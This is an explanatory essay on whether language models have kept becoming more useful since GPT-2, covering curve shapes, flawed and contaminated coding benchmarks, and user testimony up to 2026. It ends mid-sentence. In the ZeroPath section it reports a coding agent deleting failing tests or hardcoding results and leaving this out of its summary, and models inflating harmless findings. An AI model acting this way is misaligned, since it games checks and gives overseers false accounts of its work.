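# Has the usefulness of language models levelled off or kept improving since GPT-2?

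## What usefulness means and what shapes progress can take

People who have used language models for years disagree about how much the newer ones have helped them. Some say each release helps them more than the last. Others say the gains in their daily work shrank long ago, while scores on standard tests kept rising. The disagreement covers the years since OpenAI released GPT-2 in February 2019.

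A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next fragment is. It generates text by repeatedly choosing a fragment, adding it to the input and running again. Developers set the program's internal numbers, often billions of them, by training it on a very large amount of writing. GPT-2 did little more than continue the text it received. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) dates the main changes since then. In 2020, GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in its input. By 2022, developers were using human ratings to train models to follow instructions, and ChatGPT made such a model available to the public that November. From 2024, developers trained models to write out long reasoning before answering, and then to use tools.

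Unlike a chatbot, an agent can use tools. A chatbot answers one message at a time, and the person has to copy out the code, run it and report any error. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a browser. It needs a harness (some writers say "scaffold"), which is ordinary software that gives the model tools, context and repeated attempts. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes one harness in *SWE-bench Verified*, its page on a coding test. That harness runs a simple loop in which the model outputs an action, such as a command to run, and the harness executes it and returns the output.

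The harness can matter as much as the model. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports a score of 33% for a DeepSeek model on a test where DeepSeek had reported 57.6% with a different harness. So comparing the chatbot of 2023 with the agent of 2026 means comparing both different models and different harnesses.

### Usefulness and the things people measure instead

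The usefulness that matters in this dispute is what a model adds to a person's work or life, minus the time and effort spent instructing it, checking its output and fixing its errors. Hardly anyone measures this directly. People cite related measures instead, and any of these can change when usefulness doesn't.

A benchmark score is the share of a fixed set of test tasks that a model solves, usually with automatic marking. Scores can be a poor measure of usefulness. For example, *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Alaa and colleagues (2025) that scores on MedQA, a benchmark of medical knowledge, correlate only weakly with how models perform in clinical work.

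Reliability is whether a system behaves the same on repeated runs, withstands small changes and signals when it is likely to fail. This is different from usefulness. A model that declines every legal question, however the user words it, is consistent but useless for answering them. A model that suggests ten names for a shop, different every time and eight of them bad, can still be useful because the owner needs only one and can easily spot the bad ones.

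Adoption is how many people use language models. An employer who adds an assistant to everyone's email program raises adoption immediately, whether or not anyone works faster.

Revenue can even fall while usefulness holds steady. GPT-5.6 Luna, the budget tier of OpenAI's July 2026 models, costs a fifth as much per unit of text as GPT-5.5, the company's flagship from eleven weeks earlier. By Kaliaperumal's count, Luna beats GPT-5.5 on seven of the ten benchmarks of agentic and professional work in OpenAI's own tables. If those tests reflect a customer's work, that customer can switch to Luna, get at least as much help, and pay OpenAI far less.

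### Four shapes

Let $U(t)$ stand for usefulness at time $t$, or for whatever measure someone has put in its place.

Saturating progress, also called asymptotic progress, slows as it approaches a ceiling $C$. The simplest version is $U(t) = C(1 - e^{-kt})$, where the remaining gap shrinks by the same fraction each year. If that fraction is half, $U$ reaches 50%, 75% and 87.5% of the ceiling after one, two and three years.

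Linear progress, $U(t) = a + bt$, adds the same amount of usefulness every year. It can still feel as if it is slowing down, because going from 10 to 20 doubles the total, while going from 100 to 110 adds only a tenth.

When progress is exponential, $U(t) = a \cdot 2^{t/d}$, so the measure doubles every $d$ months and each doubling adds more than all the earlier ones put together. Linear and exponential progress both count as steady improvement, as long as whoever claims it gives the unit, such as points a year or a constant doubling time.

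Stepwise progress stays flat and then jumps: $U(t) = a + \sum_{t_i \le t} s_i$, where $s_i$ is the size of the jump at time $t_i$. Language models come in versions, so over short periods any user sees progress of this shape, and levelling off would mean that the jumps are shrinking. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the airspeed record as an example from another field. Three or four generations of engine each improved until they reached their limits, and then a better technology took over. The last of them, the ramjet, topped out at about 3,500 km/h, and nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor. An observer who saw the record flatten in the age of propellers would have been right that propellers had reached their limit, but wrong to conclude that aircraft had.

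### Why an early S-curve looks exponential

Most arguments about a coming plateau involve a variant of the saturating shape, the S-curve or sigmoid, which starts slowly, steepens and then levels off:

$$U(t) = \frac{C}{1 + e^{-k(t-m)}}$$

Here $m$ is the midpoint (or inflection point), after which growth slows. Long before $m$, the term $e^{-k(t-m)}$ is much larger than 1, so the S-curve is approximately $C e^{k(t-m)}$, an exponential. The S-curve falls short of that exponential by exactly the fraction $U/C$. The shortfall is 1% at 1% of the ceiling and only 10% at a tenth of the ceiling, which is too small for most measurements of AI progress to detect.

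Early data also cannot determine the height of the ceiling. Early on, the ceiling $C$ and the midpoint $m$ affect the curve only through the product $C e^{-km}$, so doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint one doubling time later gives the same early curve.

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that the model completes half the time. It fits an exponential to the results. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to the same numbers and found a midpoint of 6 June 2025, which had passed by the time they wrote. They also conceded that data alone cannot rule out either shape. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reaches much the same conclusion with a fuller statistical model, finding that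 four shapes, one of them saturating, fit METR's data about equally well. Under the plain exponential, models complete month-long tasks around September 2028, but the saturating curve almost never reaches that length.

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* notes that the first model released after Ge and colleagues' analysis did not follow their flattening curve. One model is weak evidence, and they had offered the curve as a rival hypothesis rather than a firm forecast. Still, the essay seems right that knowing exponential growth must eventually slow doesn't tell us when it will. Official forecasters of solar power, for example, predicted year after year that growth would level off, but it did not. For a trend whose causes are unknown, the essay suggests expecting it to last about as long again as it already has, which gives a 22% chance that the AI trend since 2019 will slow within two years. This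 rule assumes no knowledge of what drives the trend, so it should carry little weight.

Several S-curves can also combine into a curve that looks exponential. Ge and colleagues treat a model's capability as the product of two components, the base model and the reasoning that developers later train into it, each following its own S-curve. If the components grow equally fast but have midpoints far apart, both grow exponentially at first, so their product grows at twice the rate of either. When one levels off, the product keeps growing at the other's rate, and it flattens only after the other has passed its midpoint too. On this account, growth continues as long as people keep finding new components, and we can't tell whether they will by fitting a curve to past data.

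### The unit decides the shape

All of this assumes that the measure on the vertical axis is worth plotting. A score that cannot exceed 100% has to flatten as it nears that limit, whatever is happening to the models. If three successive models fail on 20%, then 10%, then 5% of the tasks in some job, the success rate rises by 10 points and then by only 5, even though the failure rate halves each time.

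| Model | Error rate | Accuracy | Gain in accuracy | Average tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 80% | | 5 |
| Second | 10% | 90% | 10 points | 10 |
| Third | 5% | 95% | 5 points | 20 |

The shape of progress across the same three models depends on the measure. In points of accuracy, the second improvement is half the size of the first, so progress looks asymptotic. The number of tasks per failure doubles with each model, so progress is exponential by that measure. The error rate halves with each release, so progress is linear if measured by the number of halvings.

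The unit that comes closest to measuring usefulness depends on what the person does with the output. Someone who has to read every answer closely gains little from the third model. It leaves fewer errors to repair, but reading takes as long as before. For someone who gives an agent a 20-step job that one failed step would ruin, the chance of success rises from about 1% to 12% to 36% across the three models, if failures are independent and the agent never recovers from one. Both people could describe the third model honestly and still disagree about how useful it is. Ge and colleagues credit Sinha and colleagues (2025) with the general point that shrinking gains in single-step accuracy can compound into exponential growth in the length of task that a model completes.

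Even a unit without a cap can measure progress unevenly. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that, among tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones are hardly more difficult for the models. A jump in time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold.

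Kaliaperumal converted real scores from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding tasks, from percentages to odds, meaning successes per failure. Two Anthropic models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 5, scored 49% in October 2024 and 97% in July 2026 respectively. The percentage can rise by only three more points. The odds rose from about 1 to about 32, and the fitted trend multiplies them by roughly 5.8 a year. The fit rests on 14 results, some from vendors and some from independent testers. Near the top it depends on very few tasks, since solving ten more of the 500 raises the score from 95% to 97% and the odds from 19 to 32, and there are good reasons to be suspicious of those last tasks in particular.

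### Why a benchmark score is a weak stand-in: SWE-bench Verified

Each task in SWE-bench Verified comes from a real bug report or request in one of twelve open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and has to produce a change that passes hidden tests. OpenAI published the set in August 2024, after engineers screened a larger collection for bad tasks. Scores on it became a standard part of announcements of new models.

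Even with sound tests, the score would be a limited measure of usefulness. Annotators judged that an experienced engineer could finish about nine in ten of the tasks within an hour. As Brand and Denain point out, the screening also favoured clearly written reports with unambiguous solutions, which is not how most work arrives. The marking is automatic, so a project's maintainers might still reject code that passes the tests. Contamination is another risk, since the projects and their fixes are public and can end up in the training data. Once scores near the maximum, the benchmark saturates, because too few unsolved tasks remain to distinguish a better model from one that got lucky.

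Gutierrez and colleagues tested how often the plain average of five standard benchmarks ranks two models in the same order as a preference for the more helpful one. For models with at least 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers set during training), the two rankings agreed for 54% of pairs under one measure of preference and 48% under another, close to the 50% expected by chance. The preferences came from automated raters standing in for people, so the study compares one proxy for usefulness with another. Giving more weight to the informative questions raised agreement to 78% and 62%, which suggests that the benchmarks contain some information about preference but the plain average loses most of it.

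OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores on 23 February 2026, for reasons it gives in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which looks like a plateau, and the company wanted to know whether the slowdown came from the models or the test. It picked 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently over 64 attempts and had at least six engineers review each one. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. In one, the tests require a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another, the tests check three repairs, but the description mentions only one.

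OpenAI also tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for contamination. For some tasks, each model could reproduce the original human fix or the exact wording of the problem. Gemini did so when given only a task's identifier.

The faulty tasks number about 82, or 16% of the set. If nobody could pass them from the description alone, a model that hadn't seen the answers would score at most about 84%. Five months later, Claude Opus 5 scored 97%. OpenAI described such tasks as extremely difficult or impossible, so a strong model may sometimes pass by guessing what a hidden test requires. But GPT-5.2 had already solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its written reasoning included details from the project's release notes. Broken tests probably caused part of the apparent plateau, and leaked answers part of the climb that followed.

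The number of tasks judged to be broken depends on who reviews them and how thoroughly. In June 2025, Brand and Denain inspected 40 difficult cases and estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were broken. Epoch AI, which published their review, now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, with longer and more realistic tasks. In eight months, the best models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited SWE-Bench Pro as well. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, some because their tests reject correct work and others because their tests accept incomplete work. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

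## What long-term users reported, from GPT-2 to 2026

Programmers have written most of the dated, first-hand accounts of working with language models, so these accounts cover coding much more fully than law or nursing. An improvement that mattered mainly to programmers can therefore look like an improvement for everyone.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

People found a few small uses for GPT-2 in 2019. TabNine, a programming tool, used it to suggest the rest of a line of code. The text game AI Dungeon used it to write what happened after each of the player's moves. Neither use needed the output to be right very often, since a programmer could ignore a bad suggestion and absurd scenes were part of the game's fun.

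In August 2024, Nicholas Carlini, who studies the security of machine-learning systems, wrote that the best a language model could do five years earlier was produce a paragraph that sounded like English. He described its practical utility at that time as "exactly zero" (quoted in Lakhani, 2024, *How I Use "AI"*).

In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, Carlini (2025) recalls that neither GPT-3 nor PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, changed his mind. He found PaLM's ability to explain jokes cute, but was still waiting for something useful. Around 2021 he believed, wrongly as later models showed, that training a model to predict the next fragment of text could never produce answers that stayed coherent for more than a few paragraphs.

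Carlini changed his mind by using the models. In an August 2024 post, he wrote that he had spent at least a few hours a week over the past year giving them harder and harder tasks, and he estimated that he wrote code at least 50% faster with them. Simon Willison, an independent programmer whose blog is probably the most detailed running diary of language model use, excerpts the post. Carlini used models as a tutor, to start projects in unfamiliar frameworks, to simplify code and to get through boring tasks. Another programmer, blogging at btbytes, goes through the same list and finds most of it familiar. Carlini added that models could handle only the easy tasks, not the interesting parts of his job. His reversal deserves some weight because it went against views he had stated in public, and because he wrote about his productivity seven months before he announced that he was joining Anthropic.

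In 2021, GitHub Copilot put a descendant of GPT-3 into the code editor, where it suggested the next few lines as the programmer typed. One user was sometimes impressed but often got bad completions. When that user asked Copilot about a fairly small codebase, it made up so much of the answer that asking was seldom worthwhile. By February 2025, Congdon (2025) could load up to ten files into a newer Copilot mode and ask for changes across all of them. He found the results surprisingly usable, even in Scala and Rust, which he thought models covered poorly.

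ChatGPT gave most people their first experience of a language model, but many of them didn't see what the best models could do. Willison (2024) notes in *Things we learned about LLMs in 2024* that free users mostly had models at the level of GPT-3.5 until May 2024. People who praised or complained about "ChatGPT" in 2023 may therefore have been using quite different models. Most models that year also accepted only about 4,000 to 8,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), too few for a whole book or a large program. By the end of 2024, every serious provider offered at least 100,000. Willison built many of his tools by pasting in long stretches of example code for the model to imitate.

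People used language models much more in the GPT-4 period, but were often irritated by them. In *How I use AI*, Ball kept a diary of his use. He asked ChatGPT for a command to find the longest file in a directory, got one that didn't search subfolders, and typed the right command himself. He then went an afternoon without AI because nothing in his work made him think of using it. Congdon (2024), in *How I Use AI Mid 2024*, found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released by Anthropic that June, did complex tasks that GPT-4 failed. For example, it wrote a parser (a program that breaks code into its grammatical parts) for a configuration language called Jsonnet, with very little help. In October, Willison described 14 small web tools he had made with Claude in one week.

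At the end of 2024 he was still unimpressed by agents, which seemed to him permanently "coming soon". His main reason was that models treat whatever text they are given as true. Google Search had just described a nonexistent film, "Encanto 2", using details from a fan-fiction site, and he did not see how anyone could trust an agent with the same weakness to make decisions.

In January 2025, David Crawshaw, a co-founder of the networking company Tailscale, wrote that generative models helped him program but that learning to use them had been hard, and that he sympathised with engineers who called them useless (quoted in Willison, 2025). Long-term users have had years of practice, so when they report that the models have become more useful, some of the gain may come from their own improved skill.

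### The first reports of a plateau

In *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns* (April 2024), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, argued that progress had already slowed. He was responding to Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI at work and had claimed that the capabilities of language models double every 5 to 14 months. Marcus pointed out that the study behind that figure instead measured how fast the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance was falling.

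Marcus then plotted scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. He found huge jumps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but hardly any improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo thirteen months later. He recognised that this might be because scores were nearing the test's maximum, so he turned to Connections, a *New York Times* word puzzle on which he thought bright people could score 90% or more and models came nowhere close. Scores again rose sharply with GPT-4, then only modestly with two versions of GPT-4 Turbo. He added that five to seven models had caught up with GPT-4 but none had clearly passed it, and that models still produced the hallucinations (confident false statements) and stupid errors he had warned about in 2022.

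The Connections plot is a good answer to the objection about ceilings, but it covers only a short period. Nearly three years separated GPT-3 from GPT-4, so thirteen flat months after GPT-4 could be the gap before the next step. By the end of 2024, Willison had counted 70 models from 18 organisations that ranked above the original GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes.

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first of the models trained to reason before answering. Its benefits were uneven. One user who works mainly with mathematics found reasoning models useful where earlier ones had not been, but complained that they never indicated when they were stuck, so every line needed checking. A programmer saw hardly any improvement in their own coding from o1-preview onwards. Willison doubted that many people had problems that justified the enormous amount of computing used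 by o3, o1's successor, and said that he certainly didn't.

By March 2025 Carlini thought both a plateau and continued rapid growth were plausible. Reasoning models had shown him that one supposed limit was not real. But OpenAI's new GPT-4.5 was much more expensive than GPT-4 and only slightly better on almost every benchmark, and he thought this might be "the way things are from now on".

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI risk on the forum LessWrong, was more confident that the gains were shrinking. *A Bear Case* (Ruthenis, 2025) argues that people mistake a better personality for greater intelligence. It says users loved the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet largely because it was more pleasant to talk to than OpenAI's models, and that many called GPT-4o smarter after an update that seemed to Ruthenis to change little except its manner.

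The essay's best evidence is Ruthenis's own experience with Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes long reports. The reports seemed dense and intelligent at first, but after reading more of them Ruthenis no longer thought so and judged most of the content to be poor. On subjects Ruthenis knew well, writing a report from scratch would have been easier than repairing one from Deep Research, though the tool still gave a useful overview of an unfamiliar field and was better than Google for searching. This comes close to measuring usefulness as defined earlier, because it includes the work of repair, and the result was negative for an expert and positive for a beginner.

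Ruthenis also argues that users do some of the model's thinking for it. When they brainstorm with a model and pick out the good ideas, the model gets credit for their choice. This is plausible when the quality of an answer is a matter of taste, but much less so when the user can run the answer and see whether it works. That is why the most telling complaint that spring came from someone with a product to test.

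### Valentine's security scanner

Dean Valentine and three friends founded the startup ZeroPath in June 2024. Its product uses language models to look for security flaws in large codebases. They hoped it would replace a good part of the work of penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their systems and report the weaknesses.

The scanner ran on GPT-4o at first. When the team switched to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, results on its internal benchmark jumped immediately. The new model made fewer basic mistakes, and it described flaws and judged their severity better. After that the team tried nearly every major release billed as an improvement. In March 2025 Valentine reported that an October upgrade of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (often called 3.6) had helped a little and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had helped less. OpenAI's o-series reasoning models did worse than 3.6 in the scanner's main role. The team had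 not tried GPT-4.5 because it cost too much to deploy. The scanner had improved a lot since August 2024, but Valentine credited his team's ordinary engineering for that. Other founders in the startup programme Y Combinator, working in other industries, described similar experiences with new models to him.

This is better evidence than most testimony because the team kept the job roughly constant and swapped the model, but it covers only about seven months. The internal benchmark had begun to saturate as soon as Claude 3.5 Sonnet arrived, so it may have had little room to show later gains, although Valentine saw no large change in how many new bugs his developers could find either. The team had also built its prompts around ordinary chat models. Another developer of security scanners replied that their team had seen the same pattern but couldn't tell whether the reasoning models were worse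 at the job or just needed different prompts. That developer counted Claude 3.6 and 3.7 as big releases, however, and so agreed with Valentine less than the reply suggested.

Valentine considered three explanations for the gap between the scores and his experience, one of which was cheating. AI companies have strong reasons to exaggerate, nobody has been prosecuted for training on test answers, and almost all the benchmarks in the companies' announcements had public test sets. He guessed that cheating explained part of the gap. A Google DeepMind employee replied that the company works hard to keep test data out of training, and reported having personally looked into an allegation of leakage. The employee conceded that there was probably some overfitting to well-known benchmarks.

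Kagi, a subscription search engine with no model of its own to promote, provided a more independent check. It tests models on short questions that it keeps off the internet, and in February 2025 its ranking looked similar to the public ones. GPT-4.5 scored 69%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 53% and the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet 44%, so leaked answers cannot explain all of the gains. But the ranking differed from Valentine's experience at work. GPT-4o scored 48%, above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Valentine had found the move from GPT-4o to Claude the largest improvement of all.

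That supports his second explanation, that benchmarks don't capture usefulness. Most benchmarks are self-contained puzzles that a model can solve in a few hundred tokens. Finding a serious flaw in a real product means working through more code than the model can take in at once, inferring what the software is supposed to protect, and seeing where that protection fails. Valentine said he would pay more attention to tests such as Claude Plays Pokémon, in which a model has to remember what it learned half an hour earlier. Several people replied that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had got much further in that game than earlier versions. Others pointed out that success there depends heavily on the harness and on how much of a walkthrough the model has memorised.

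The third explanation was misalignment, meaning that the models were capable enough but had been trained toward the wrong goals. ZeroPath's customers have far more warnings than they can handle and want to hear only about flaws that endanger software in active use. Valentine's team explained this to the models at length, but the models still reported harmless oddities as dangerous. He suspected that training on conversations had made the models favor answers that sound clever, and that pointing out a possible problem sounds cleverer than confirming that the code is fine. A person in a chat can ignore these reports, but the errors accumulate in a product that passes one model's output to the next. Another user described a worse case of misalignment, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working as a coding agent, would delete failing tests or replace a calculation with a fixed number, and then leave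 this out of its summary.

The most striking reply came from someone at a market research and consulting firm. Over roughly the same months that Valentine saw little change, the firm had gone from offering staff an hour of training on free tools to believing it could automate about half of its work for $50 per person a month. Some of that change probably came from the firm learning to use the tools. But the reply suggests that Valentine's finding was about his task and his way of using the models, and that he overreached when he extended it to their economic usefulness in general.

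### Flaw-finding since 2025

ZeroPath has since reported, in December 2025, that its tool found seven flaws in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. In March 2026 it described 36 security fixes to sudo, a program that controls administrator rights on many computers. Researchers at the security firm Qualys had rediscovered one of those flaws. Zeltser's outside profile of the company, *ZeroPath*, cites a detection rate of 81.7%, against about 40% for a competitor, and classes such figures as company claims that one independent researcher's tests partly support. None of this separates the effect of better models from that of better engineering, which was the point of Valentine's original complaint. An undated comment in the discussion of his post does credit the models, and calls the situation "completely different". Its writer was also finding flaws, using OpenAI's recent Codex models.

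Other results from the period are mixed. *ZeroDayBench*, a 2026 conference paper, tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 on 22 new critical flaws in open-source software and found that the models could not yet find and patch the flaws on their own. Yet in January 2026 the security startup AISLE reported, in *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days*, that its system had discovered all 12 flaws newly announced in OpenSSL, the encryption software behind much of the internet. AISLE sells the system, and people chose its targets and supervised it. Specialised software built around the model may explain much of the difference from the benchmark result.

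Anthropic then released Claude Mythos Preview, at first to only about 50 organisations because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Schneier relays Anthropic's account that the model found thousands of flaws across every major operating system and browser. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic and include Carlini, call the model a "step-change" in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*. A penetration tester weighed the sceptics' case in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* and accepted that the model had found only one minor bug in cURL, a common tool for transferring data. He or she also noted that reports from Firefox and the security company Palo Alto Networks showed the opposite pattern.

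ZeroPath's *Introducing CatastropheBench* (Valentine, 2026) describes Valentine's latest test. Agents get current source code, with no hints or internet access, and must use an unknown flaw to run their own code on the system. Valentine wants the score to stay at zero. The first run used some of the internet's most important software, and every model scored zero. A test like this can warn of a catastrophe, but it can't measure gradual improvement among models that still score zero.

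The improvement in flaw-finding may not refute Valentine's general claim, even though he had proposed security work as a litmus test of how well models generalise beyond narrow programming tasks. Thomas Ptacek, a former vulnerability researcher quoted in Willison (2026), argues that security work may be the kind of software engineering best suited to language models, since flaws follow patterns, examples are plentiful and a tool can confirm each success. If Ptacek is right, we can infer little from large gains in security about work without those features.

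### GPT-5 and Newport's plateau

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Many users were disappointed, and more than 4,000 signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o. Two weeks after the release, Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology and work, described GPT-5 in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* as better than its predecessors at some things and worse at others. Gary Marcus called it "overdue, overhyped, and underwhelming". He told Newport that he heard few companies say that 2025's models were much more useful to them than 2024's, even though the newer models scored better on benchmarks.

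In his explanation, Newport distinguishes two stages of training. In pre-training, a model learns from enormous amounts of text, and scaling up this stage had produced the leaps to GPT-3 and GPT-4. When the returns diminished, companies turned to post-training, which refines an existing model for particular kinds of task. Newport expected post-training to keep improving products, but without the large practical leaps of earlier years.

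Readers who commented on his essay had very different experiences depending on their work. One researcher in a small specialism asked GPT-5's reasoning version about a puzzle from work. It answered with confident nonsense, then made up references and attributed them to the person who had posed the puzzle. Another reader had used reasoning models at work for more than a year and reported large gains in productivity.

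A developer who posts on LessWrong as sam b 1 disagreed with the gloomy reading. Within a month of GPT-5's release, the developer reported that the model, using OpenAI's command-line agent, could usually test, debug and fix problems in a real codebase from start to finish, which Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 had almost never managed. The comparison involved a different harness as well as a different model, but the improvement was the kind of practical leap that Newport did not expect. Newport was probably right that the gains would be uneven, since post-training works best where a machine can check the answer. But the following months showed that he underestimated how much difference they could make in programming.

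### The jump in coding agents

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025. Willison had tried a preview over the weekend, and the model had done most of the work on a large overhaul of his software library sqlite-utils, changing 39 files in two days. The preview expired before he had finished. Willison (2025) reports in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* that he then switched back to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and kept working at the same pace.

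Six weeks later, Willison (2026) called the same release, together with GPT-5.2, an inflection point. He thought the models had become only a little better, but enough to cross an "invisible capability line" and solve many harder coding problems. This is compatible with his earlier report, because both Claude models could handle the overhaul, so it could not show a difference between them, and Willison admitted on launch day that he had run out of tasks just beyond the models' reach. His explanation also fits the arithmetic of the 20-step job, in which fewer errors per step greatly raise the chance of finishing.

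Many other programmers reported a jump at about that time. Willison collected some of their accounts in his blog's *15 posts tagged "november-2025-inflection"* (2026). Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote in February 2026 that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". Max Woolf, a data scientist who had been sceptical of agents, found the new models an order of magnitude better than those of a few months earlier. He had tried to make them fail by giving them jobs that would have taken him months, but they kept completing the work correctly.

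Some of these users are persuasive because they had been unimpressed before. Chris Ashworth, who makes software for theatres, had checked AI tools repeatedly for two years and thought they were garbage. In January 2026 he used them to build a polished lighting application in a few days, and he called the change astonishing. The computer scientist Donald Knuth learned that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had worked on for several weeks, and said he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI. Ruthenis's explanation doesn't cover these cases, because a charming personality can't account for a correct solution to a mathematical problem.

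Tobias Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, set an AI agent to speed up a piece of software that hundreds of people had refined over 20 years. After about 120 automated experiments, the software ran 53% faster on the project's benchmarks. Lütke had 974 automatic tests to catch mistakes and a single number to improve, and many jobs have neither.

The value of the new work is harder to judge than its difficulty. Paul Ford, who used to run a software consultancy, estimated in the *New York Times* that rebuilding his personal website would once have cost him $25,000, and that he would have charged a client $350,000 to convert a data set that he now converted for a friend. Those were prices for the old way of doing the work, and nobody was going to pay them. Ford was spending about half an hour a day on side projects that had waited a decade, and Ashworth's application had an audience of three. The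 work was useful, because people got things they wanted and would otherwise have gone without, but it was worth far less than those prices suggest.

Willison's collection also favours people who noticed a jump, because that is what the tag is for. These people disagree about when the jump happened and what caused it. Willison places it in November and Karpathy in December. Willison credits GPT-5.1 on the tag page but GPT-5.2 in his January note. Fowler (2026), in *November Inflection*, stresses the combination of Opus 4.5 with the Claude Code harness, and sam b 1 had already reported something similar with GPT-5 in the summer. These differences are roughly what we would expect if the tools improved fairly smoothly and became good enough for different people at different times, though so many reports within two months do suggest an unusually large step.

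In 2026, too, one experienced programmer reported that coding assistants had become no more useful for their work. When the programmer first used them, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they gave a small speed-up on a few unusually well-defined tasks. About a year later, the latest models and harnesses gave the same small speed-up on the same sort of task. The programmer had recently stopped using coding assistants altogether, tired of maintaining the cluttered code they wrote.

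The same programmer still thought Claude could match or exceed his or her own ability when it had all the relevant information, and had seen it do remarkable things after long, detailed instructions. But writing those instructions often took more effort than doing the job. An agent can gather the information itself, but it does so before it understands the problem, and in this programmer's experience that was usually where it went wrong. Demonstrations leave out the work of giving the model the information it needs. The need for this information also helps explain why other users were more enthusiastic. Their projects often began from nothing or came with thorough tests, so the agent had less to find out.

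Scattered Thoughts' *artificial adventures* describes repeatedly accepting AI-written changes, then returning to the code and finding "fresh horrors" missed the first time. Someone reporting on such a project in its first week would have left out the work of repairing them.

Agents had made less progress outside programming. In March, Kirgis (2026) wrote in *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* that models could now "sort of" operate a computer by themselves, which they couldn't before, but that they were so slow that most people would still rather do the task themselves unless they could leave the model running for hours.

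### What users can and cannot tell us

These accounts are most useful for showing whether a particular task has become possible. Willison advises people to write down the tasks that models fail and try them again on each new release. According to Latent Space, a podcast for AI engineers, Carlini similarly built a personal benchmark from jobs he had needed AI for. Such records don't depend on how impressive a model feels. In 2019 no model could write a useful program from a description, in 2024 one could write a parser with a little help, and in 2026 agents were completing projects that their users estimated at months of work.

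The accounts are much less useful for judging how fast models improved. Carlini estimated a 50% gain in speed, the consultant counted half of a firm's tasks, and Woolf spoke of an order of magnitude without naming the quantity. No one can plot those three on a single curve. Even one person's estimates from different years may not be comparable, because people's standards rise as they get used to better models, and programmers can misjudge how much faster AI makes them.

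User reports also depend on how close a user's tasks are to the limit of what models can do. Even if models improve at a constant rate, users will notice nothing if models can already do their tasks or are far from being able to. Users whose tasks are just out of reach will report a breakthrough. Willison reported no noticeable difference from a model in November 2025, because earlier models could already do his tasks, and a breakthrough from the same model in January 2026.

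## How users came to judge unchanged models more harshly

Users have complained that almost every popular language model "got dumber" some time after its release. In the summer of 2023 many enthusiasts were convinced this had happened to GPT-4. Willison doubted it, and thought people were probably noticing more of the model's flaws "now that the novelty has worn off". If he was right, the same effect could explain some reports that models have stopped improving, because a user whose standards rise as fast as the models improve will see no progress.

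Complaints can't show whether a model got worse or its users got stricter, since both lead to the same complaint. To tell which happened, researchers need people to judge an unchanged model at different dates without knowing which model it is. The voting site Chatbot Arena had incidentally been collecting such judgments, and Chen, Zheng and Zhu analysed more than a million of them in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026).

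### Blind votes on frozen models

A visitor to Arena types a prompt and gets answers from two anonymous models. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one of the models, a tie, or "both are bad". The site shows the models' names only after the vote. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that the site favours pairing models of similar strength because those contests are the most uncertain.

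Arena's public rankings rest mainly on relative verdicts, in which a user picks the better of two answers. Preferring one answer doesn't establish that either is good, as Arena's Gostev pointed out in a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026). A user who votes "Both are bad" gives an absolute verdict that neither answer is good enough.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu kept only votes between two models that do not change after release. They included 33 dated versions that companies publish as fixed, such as gpt-4-0613, and 73 models whose parameters anyone can download. They left out 23 names, such as gemini-pro, that can point to different models at different times. That left 1,260,967 votes, cast between 1 May 2023 and 14 August 2024.

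Their model of a vote is simple. The voter perceives the two answers as having quality $q_a$ and $q_b$, and has a threshold $r$ that an answer must reach to be acceptable. The voter rejects both when even the better one falls short:

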